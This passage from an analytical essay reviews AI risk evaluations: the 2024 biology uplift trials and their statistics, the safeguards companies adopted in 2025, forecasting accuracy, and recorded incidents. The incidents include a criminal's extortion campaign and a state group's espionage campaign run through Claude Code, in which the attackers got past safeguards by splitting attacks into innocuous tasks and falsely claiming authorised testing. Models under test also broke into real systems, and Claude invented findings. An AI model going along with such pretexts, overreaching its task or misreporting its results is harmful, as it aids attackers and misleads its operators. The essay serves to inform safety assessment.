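OpenAI's cyber ratings also rose. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o's cyber risk as low because the model did not advance the exploitation of real vulnerabilities enough for a medium rating. About 19 months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for high cyber capability. OpenAI had already applied similar safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

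The GPT-4o rating was a claim about that model, and nothing in the later record refutes it. The change to high is harder to interpret. OpenAI revised its framework between the two ratings, so they aren't directly comparable. OpenAI also said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the high threshold and was acting as a precaution. This means that OpenAI could no longer show the model was below the threshold, which is a weaker claim than saying the model had reached it. The Zero Energy results make this distinction less important for OpenAI's newest models.

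### Two biology trials

In biology, too, the first evidence came from experts questioning a model through a chat window. For the GPT-4 system card, they asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines about weapons. GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours of research with no loss of accuracy. But OpenAI also reported that many answers were too vague to use or contained errors that would delay an attacker, and that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to produce a weapon.

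Expert judgments of the answers can't show how much better a would-be attacker would do with the model than without it. Two trials published in January 2024 tried to measure this difference, which researchers call uplift: *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the research institute RAND, and OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Both randomly assigned people to work with the internet alone or with the internet and a language model, and experts scored what they wrote.

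| | RAND | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 teams of three in the main comparison | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, each working alone |
| Comparison group | Four teams with the internet only | Half the biologists and half the students, with the internet only |
| Model | One of two unnamed models from summer 2023 | GPT-4, in a version for the biologists that did not refuse |
| Time | Seven weeks, at most 80 hours per person | One session of up to five hours |
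| Work | A written plan for an invented scenario | Five research questions, one for each stage of making a weapon |
| Average effect of the model | 0.22 points lower on a 9-point scale | 0.88 points higher for biologists and 0.25 for students, on a 10-point scale |
| Statistically significant? | No (p = 0.64) | No, after correction for multiple tests |

Both trials compared people with and without a chatbot that answered questions. OpenAI had switched off GPT-4's browsing and data analysis tools for security reasons. The trials are a useful parallel to the agent tests, but because neither tested an agent, they can't confirm or refute any claim about autonomous systems.

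### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

RAND's p-value of 0.64 means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. It does not show that the models had no effect. The 95% range for the true effect, calculated from RAND's scores, runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The trial could easily have missed a benefit of 0.8 points, which would have raised the internet-only teams' average score of 3.52 by more than a fifth.

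With so few teams, results depended more on who was on a team than on which tools it had. RAND ran three extra teams outside the main comparison. Two of them, whose members knew little about biology or language models, came last and third from last among all 15 despite having a model. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's refusals, came first. But Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of the scientific literature, and its plan was graded without the round of discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

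Refusals also affected the result. One of the two models declined to answer many detailed questions, and most of its users turned to search engines instead. The trial measured the models with their safeguards on, so it is weaker evidence of how much relevant information they contained. In OpenAI's trial, the biologists had a version of GPT-4 that answered directly, which may be one reason the estimated effect was larger.

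OpenAI had more participants but also made many comparisons. It compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for biologists and students, then applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. If OpenAI counted all 50 comparisons, the threshold for each was 0.001. With 25 people in each group, a test that strict would miss a real effect of half a standard deviation more than nine times in ten. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects and added in a footnote that a test of total accuracy alone, without the correction, would have been significant.

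The correction reduces the risk of false alarms, which is sensible when a researcher is testing a new drug or theory. But OpenAI itself noted that in a safety test, a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. It also counted the answers that scored at least 8 out of 10, its level for increased concern. More people reached that level with GPT-4 on almost every question, but again the differences were not statistically significant.

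Both studies' headline conclusions were stronger than these numbers justify. OpenAI said that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift", but its trial could detect only very large effects, so it couldn't rule out a more than mild one. RAND placed attack planning beyond the models' "capability frontier". Its results better supported the conclusion that planning was hard for everyone, since no team in either group produced a plan that the graders considered satisfactory. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that March, argued that nobody should treat either study as conclusive and that their main value was in helping researchers design better ones.

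Both claims were about particular models used by particular people, so they are closest to model claims. Neither study gave grounds for reassurance about later models. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had not measured how far the models were from the knowledge an attacker would need, and OpenAI thought future systems might provide sizable benefits to malicious people.

### Biology tests after GPT-4

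By the time the two trials appeared, newer models were overtaking experts on written questions. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on open-ended biology questions. Models first beat them in early 2024 and were up to 60% better by late 2025. Models first wrote workable protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) in late 2024, and the Institute confirmed some of these in a laboratory. By late 2025, the best models were up to 90% better than experts at advising people whose experiments had gone wrong.

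Those results measure the models' knowledge. The Institute also ran an uplift study, which bears more directly on the conclusions of 2024. People with no scientific training tried to write a protocol for a virology procedure, some with the internet and some with a leading model. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if one in five people succeeded with the internet alone, just over half would succeed with a model.

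Neither RAND nor OpenAI found an effect this clear. The models were newer this time, but the participants, task and design also differed, so it is unclear from the results how much of the change came from the models. The earlier trials may still have been right about GPT-4 and its contemporaries, but the new results rule out using them as reassurance about the models of 2025.

Carrying out a feasible protocol takes equipment, materials and practical skill. So far, models appear to help novices much less in the laboratory, partly because novices don't recognize the models' mistakes. The Institute also tested agents on a design task in genetic engineering. When given search and software tools, the models became good at retrieving the information they needed but still struggled to complete the whole design.

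### The safeguards of 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI both activated stronger safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 protections it had been preparing. In one of its tests, a trial much like those of 2024, people with Opus 4 and the internet wrote much better plans than people with only the internet. In July, OpenAI treated its RL-trained ChatGPT agent as having high capability in biology.

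As with GPT-5.3-Codex, these decisions do not prove that the models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out as it had for earlier models. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described its decision as a precaution.

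The companies faced the same kind of uncertainty that RAND and OpenAI had faced in 2024, but they drew the opposite practical conclusion. Many readers were reassured when the early 2024 trials failed to show an effect, whereas the companies added safeguards in 2025 when their tests failed to rule one out. Part of the change came from stronger models, whose scores had risen a great deal. The rest came from a shift in the burden of proof, from showing an effect to ruling one out. Counting the 2025 safeguards as evidence of a failed forecast would therefore wrongly attribute the whole change to the models.

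## Recorded attacks and incidents

Most of the cyber and replication tests left out active defenders. Real attacks target systems whose owners may be watching, so a successful attack shows that the ability existed, at least for those attackers using that model.

The absence of reported attacks does much less to show that none occurred. An attack becomes public only if someone notices the intrusion, discovers that a model was involved, and publishes that finding. If each incident independently had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would still be a 12% chance that none of 20 incidents did. Microsoft's statement in February 2024 that it had found no significant attacks using the models it monitored was therefore only weak reassurance. Eighteen months later, Anthropic described in detail a significant attack that used a model.

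### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and demand money for not releasing it. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. In ransom notes, the criminal demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and sometimes more.

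Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find vulnerable ones, collected login details inside the victims' networks, and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It then sorted the stolen files, used the victims' financial records to set the ransom, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal supplied a file of standing instructions that listed preferred methods and falsely described the work as authorised security testing.

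Anthropic did not estimate Claude's share of the work or list its errors, though it mentioned that some early attempts to evade security software failed. Its descriptions of the human role seem to conflict. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop. In November the company wrote that people had been "very much still in the loop" in this case. These could both be true if the agent carried out every step while a person decided when to start each one. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic named no victims and the prompts and ransom notes it printed are simulated examples.

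### Espionage with a few minutes of supervision

The case reported in November was more automated. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

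The group built a program that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to several instances of Claude Code. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. They used mostly standard open-source hacking tools, so the new part was largely the scaffolding.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen logins to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours searching and copying a database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes. People therefore accounted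 for between 1% and 14% of the time spent in these examples.

Such percentages depend heavily on what is counted. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, number and pattern of requests, which sometimes reached several per second. That measure would also credit an ordinary scanning program with nearly all of the work. People made most of the decisions that could have stopped an attack, so counting only those decisions would give people the larger share.

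Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported logins that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. The 2023 agents also invented results, and because nobody corrected them, one such mistake could ruin a whole run. An operator who discards the false results loses some time but can still complete the attack.

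Some outside researchers doubted how autonomous the operation was. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called it "a hybrid model" and found the 90% figure hard to believe. She thought existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiency. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University considered many of the details plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial and was more worried that an AI had largely coordinated them.

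None of the three critics denied that intrusions had taken place, and they are probably right that the percentage means little. But Claude also wrote attack code for particular flaws and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which is harder to do with an ordinary script. The state-linked groups that OpenAI reported in early 2024 had used its models mostly for small supporting tasks. Anthropic reported that by late 2025 a state-linked group was using Claude to carry out the intrusions.

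### Software flaws found with AI

Several of the main incidents of 2026 began with a flaw in widely used software. Adversary Wire's *First Confirmed AI-Built Zero-Day* (2026) reports that in May Google disclosed that it had disrupted a planned mass attack. The attack relied on a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's makers) in a common administration tool. A language model had written the program that exploited it.

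In July, researchers at the security company Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to run code on a WordPress site without logging in. The search took about ten hours and cost about $25 in computing, according to the company's *wp2shell* (2026). Attackers were exploiting the flaw less than two days after the patch. The Next Web's *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress flaws, and AI found the way in* says the attacks began within hours and that the attackers also used AI.

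GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy attack, but a model that appears to be a version of it found a flaw affecting hundreds of millions of websites. A model that can't carry out a whole attack may still be very useful for one step if people or other programs can do the rest.

PHP is a programming language behind some 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers had found bugs in it in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so the bugs stayed in the software. In 2026 a team at Calif used AI to develop working exploits. The judgement that the bugs could not be exploited, like a low-risk finding about a model, held only for the methods available when it was made.

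On 21 October, the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, publicly released fixes for a set of flaws known together as PHP2Shell, after spending months getting the fixes to the largest hosting companies. By the next day, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to use the flaws (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked, though Japanese banks had gone offline.

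Successful attacks came to light within about a week. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six. Another firm, Dream, described a campaign by a suspected Chinese group that started with about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed these to 240, and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. On 22 of those, the attackers only left themselves a way back in. The other two appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and from these the attackers also obtained passwords and a list of the organisation's users. Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, gives the total as 25 firewall and management servers. The manufacturer, Palo Alto Networks, confirmed attacks on a small number of customers.

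Dream found that the attackers had installed Claude Code and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but this doesn't show how much of the work the AI tools did.

These numbers are tiny compared with the number of installations at risk. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, the flaws potentially affected more than 22.6 million exposed installations, but the attackers had not compromised any WordPress site. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* came to the same conclusion. As of 30 October, nobody had reported the mass exploitation that many had feared.

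Whittaker attributes the lack of damage to the secrecy before the release and the difficulty of exploiting the bugs. Most attacks needed code tailored to each target, whereas in July attackers had been able to hit WordPress sites in bulk. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of damage doesn't settle the question, because a month without damage could result from either early patching or an exaggerated danger. The officials' statement on 22 October was also a poor guide to the wider situation, since Amazon later said that some exploitation had taken place before the public release.

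### Break-ins during safety tests

In July 2026 some evaluations caused the kind of harm they were meant to measure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into servers at the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to OpenAI's brief report on a breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, also during an evaluation.

About a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic announced that its models had compromised three outside organisations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude's prompt described its environment as simulated, with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner had left the environment online, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. The models also lacked the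 safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public versions.

People had asked Anthropic's models to hack computers, and the models hacked the wrong ones. Nobody had set out to misuse the models, which weren't pursuing a goal of their own either.

Two of the three organisations told Anthropic that they had not noticed the intrusion, and the company was still trying to reach the third. That real defenders missed these attacks weakens a common objection to simulated networks, which is that nobody is watching them. The public learned of the break-ins because Anthropic reviewed its own tests and published the result, whereas a criminal would have had no reason to disclose them.

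### Replication outside the laboratory

As of 5 December 2026, no AI system had been publicly confirmed to keep copies of itself running without human help. Agents had copied themselves in laboratories, but a 2025 study cited by Live Science argued that copying alone does not make a system dangerous, because autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools and networks matter far more.

The closest recorded case to a sighting of stray AI agents came in September. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who call themselves Swarmchasers and look for traces of these agents, such as odd names and repeated phrases. They had linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds consisted of only a few posts. Much of the activity had not been independently confirmed,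 and the volunteers had not traced most of the newly found sites to any company.

A post on a wiki shows at most that an agent could write to the site. The agent's owner may still be running it and paying for the model. To confirm self-sustaining replication, investigators would have to find the running copies, show that an earlier copy had created them, and rule out that a person was paying the bills or restarting the program.

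The lack of a confirmed case is more informative for closed models than for open ones, because the company that runs a closed model receives every request an agent sends to it. A copy of an open model on a hijacked computer sends no requests to its developer, so a small number of copies could go unnoticed for some time. A large number would be harder to hide because they would use a lot of other people's computing power.

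### Which harms the early tests had looked for

| Harm | Public record by early December 2026 | Who directed it | Did tests in 2023 or early 2024 look for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion | One campaign that may have affected 17 or more organisations | A criminal | In part: OpenAI's experts tested separate hacking skills, and ARC Evals tested phishing |
| Espionage | About 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions | A state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | In part: the same skills, but not a whole campaign under human supervision |
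| Discovery of exploitable flaws in widely used software | WordPress and PHP | Security researchers, followed by attackers | Yes: OpenAI's experts found GPT-4 poor at finding new flaws |
| Accidental break-ins by agents under test | Several cases in July 2026 | Evaluators had set hacking tasks but did not intend these attacks | No: overseers prevented harm but did not measure this risk |
| Self-sustaining copies | No confirmed case | Not applicable | Yes: this was the main subject of ARC's tests |

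The 2023 replication tests focused on the only harm in this table with no confirmed case. People directed every attack in the table except the break-ins during safety tests. The human attackers needed many of the skills a replicating agent would need, including working on unfamiliar computers and recovering from errors, but they didn't need an agent that could work alone.

ARC's first test of GPT-4 resembled the espionage campaign more closely than the stricter follow-up study did, because humans helped the model. Requiring an agent to work alone made sense for measuring replication, but it was little help in predicting what an agent could do for a criminal willing to spend ten minutes checking its results.

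People have also handled the identity checks and bank accounts that an agent would need to earn an income. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, and who appeared unable to do basic technical work without it. Claude did much of the work, while people supplied the false identities and collected the salaries.

These records don't show how often such incidents happen. The August 2025 report contains ten case studies, while a catalogue of security publications lists 37 tracked groups under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. The increase could reflect more misuse, more customers or better detection, and the figures cover only one company's models. No developer can count attackers who run an open model on their own machines.

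## How human forecasters did over the same period

Few evaluators in 2023 said when later models would become dangerous. But experts and professional forecasters have given dates and probabilities for many AI milestones, and enough of those forecasts can now be checked to show how hard the forecasting was.

One of the forecasters' worst misses concerned biology. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when an AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did it more than five years earlier, by April 2025, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of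 safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey.

### How to score a probability

Forecasters often use the Brier score to measure accuracy. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecast of 50% gets 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

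The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives an example from a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025, so the forecast scores (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95. AI experts had said 8.6%, which scores 0.84. If AI had failed, both groups would have scored below 0.01.

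Forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe. If an event's true chance is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope in *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest, and so best, when *p* equals *q*. But a single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 2.3% chance do happen about once in 43 times. Judging a forecaster takes many questions, preferably unrelated ones.

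The 2023 statements can't be given Brier scores. When Kinniment and colleagues called it "highly unlikely" that casual users would come close to ARA, they might have meant 10% or 1%. A 10% forecast would score 0.81 if it happened and 0.01 if it didn't, while a 1% forecast would score 0.98 or 0.0001. They also set no date for checking the forecast, and readers could disagree about what counted as coming close.

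Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how to make such a phrase precise enough to score. It calls Anthropic's prediction "very unlikely" to come true, then defines the powerful AI in question and puts the chance of it by early 2027 at about 6%. That forecast will get a Brier score of 0.004 if the AI doesn't arrive by then and 0.88 if it does.

### Contests before the first reasoning models

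Forecasters were already underestimating AI before reinforcement learning produced capable agents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a forecasting contest that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. On benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems, the actual scores were so high that forecasters had considered them very unlikely. Steinhardt and the crowd on the website Metaculus made the best-calibrated forecasts. Machine learning researchers improved by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

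The 2022 tournament, with 169 participants, had a similar result. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, and experts gave them 24.6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from the same tournament with two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. On the 38 questions settled by 2025, individual experts and superforecasters did not beat either rule. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

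This result reflects less badly on the forecasters than it might seem to, because the questions also covered nuclear weapons, climate technology and other subjects in which little changed or trends simply continued. Assuming no change would have produced terrible forecasts of AI benchmarks. Still, the result suggests that extending a trend line through a few years of data would have been about as accurate as the professionals' forecasts, though nobody had such data for agents in 2023.

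### Forecasts for 2025

AI-focused forecasters did much better over a single year. At the end of 2024, a group called AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, mostly its followers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
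| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts missed by an average of 10 percentage points, while a forecast of no change from the old scores would have missed by 40. This comparison slightly overstates the forecasters' skill, because OpenAI announced o3's scores soon after the survey opened, and those who answered late could have known that the FrontierMath score had already jumped to 24%. Even so, a forecast of no change from o3's scores would have missed by about 30 points.

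Forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability. Based on their written explanations, Epoch AI thinks some forecasters failed to extend the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores that might bring scrutiny.

The participants also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. All three ratings went up, so the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Many participants had doubted that models could give novices meaningful help with CBRN weapons. OpenAI's first high rating in biology was a precaution, so the 30% may have been a better forecast of what the models could do than of how OpenAI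 would rate them.

Half of this unusual group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Their forecasts on these benchmarks were close to the actual results, though such views might have led them to overestimate progress. Those who expected slower progress towards human-level machines were about equally accurate.

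### How long a task by the end of 2026?

Time horizons allow the most direct test because several well-informed people forecast the same quantity for the same date. In late 2025, when the record 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, a METR employee informally polled colleagues about how long it would be by the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Only 12 people answered the first question and ten the second. Their answers imply a median a little above 20 hours, about twice what the seven-month doubling time would have given from that starting point. One reader objected that this was far above trend.

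Cotra made a similar forecast on 14 January 2026. By then Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

That forecast looked too low within seven weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. It at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that would take a person more than eight hours. On 5 March Cotra raised her end-of-year guess to over 100 hours. She also wondered whether the measure would still make sense at that length, since a project that takes months can usually be split into shorter tasks and shared among many agents.

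| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Made in | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend, extended from Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | Just under 20 hours |
| METR staff | Late 2025 | Slightly over 20 hours |
| Cotra, first forecast | January 2026 | 24 hours |
| Cotra, revised | March 2026 | Over 100 hours |

METR's November update gives a provisional answer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours, both METR's staff and Cotra's first forecast were too low by a factor of nearly two. That error is modest given that the horizon grows tenfold in a year, and 40 hours is at the edge of the range Cotra gave in January. If results from a new set of tasks count,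 METR's staff would score 0.10 on the 16-hour question and 0.50 on the 32-hour one.

Cotra's revised forecast of 100 hours now looks too high. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would take almost five months to grow from 40 hours to 100, reaching that level in the spring of 2027. Cotra seems to have reacted too strongly to one noisy measurement, though the revised forecast was still more accurate than a forecast of no progress beyond five hours.

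### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored by group

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by different groups with what happened between early 2025 and October 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but readers who took their promises of "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast progress well.

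| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours reached in April |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
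| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a forecast that scores 0.86 if the solution counts.

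Todd gives two reasons for having guessed too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone looking at agent results close to zero in 2023 could easily have made the same mistake.

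Scoring forecasts before their deadline biases the results towards finding that people expected too little. A forecast for December can prove too low by April, but it can't be shown to be too high until December. Todd's own prediction that frontier AI revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may still prove too high. Early scoring can't explain the size of the misses on FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench Pro, which no later result could undo, but it makes the overall tally look more one-sided than it will be once all the deadlines have passed.

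### A shared bias or a shared surprise?

Six forecasts that are all too low may be only weak evidence of bias, because their errors may share a cause. Suppose every forecaster chose a forecast midway between a slow trend and a fast one, and the two trends were equally likely. All six forecasts would be too low if the fast trend turned out to be right, which had a one in two chance of happening. If the errors were independent and each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of all six being too low would be only one in 64.

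The forecasts from 2025 and 2026 are much closer to the second case. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning. That one change affected coding, mathematics and revenue together. The forecasters also relied on much of the same evidence, so their errors shouldn't count as several independent failures. Todd, Cotra and METR's staff were all watching METR's chart. So was the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In early 2026, two of its forecasters moved their median dates for automated coding more than a year earlier, in one case from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new METR data (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

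Superforecasters' predictions were also too low in Steinhardt's contest and in the 2022 tournament. Both took place before the first reasoning models, so the arrival of those models can't explain the errors. Superforecasters were again among the furthest off in Todd's comparison. They seem to habitually expect little change, which works well for most geopolitical questions but badly for AI benchmarks.

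Forecasters did not always underestimate progress. The 2022 tournament's participants were too optimistic about climate technology, and expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. The 2025 forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Cotra, who came third among the 421, guessed too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. People who followed AI closely seem not to have consistently guessed too high or too low, but they were slow to believe that the pace had changed. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. By November it had not slowed, since time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

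### Effects outside the benchmarks

Forecasters made different errors about AI's effects on the world. Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The 421 forecasters of 2025 predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

In August 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* reviewed ten practical predictions that Cotra had made in January. It reports that AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved every problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. No agent was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether one could manage a child's birthday party. Cotra thought that milestones overall were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but that poor reliability and judgement kept agents from organising the wedding.

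Revenue is a large exception. The 2025 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year between them, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. AI research may be another exception. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Effects have been slow mainly where agents need judgement, physical skill or other people's cooperation.

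The forecasters' clearest overestimate was about a laboratory study. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt basic molecular biology, some with only the internet and others with language models as well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many of the novices would complete all three core tasks.

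| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, so a small benefit from the models could have gone unnoticed, but not one as large as the median forecast. Superforecasters were the most accurate, perhaps because the caution that hurt their benchmark forecasts helped them here. The virologists were the least accurate, although they knew the work best.

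The two biology surveys also show that a test score can be only loosely connected to harm. Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. o3 had matched that team by the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, yet their respondents' median estimate for a similar disaster was still 0.3%. The groups and definitions differed, and some respondents may not have known about o3's result. The median fell to 0.2% after respondents learned how the novices had done.
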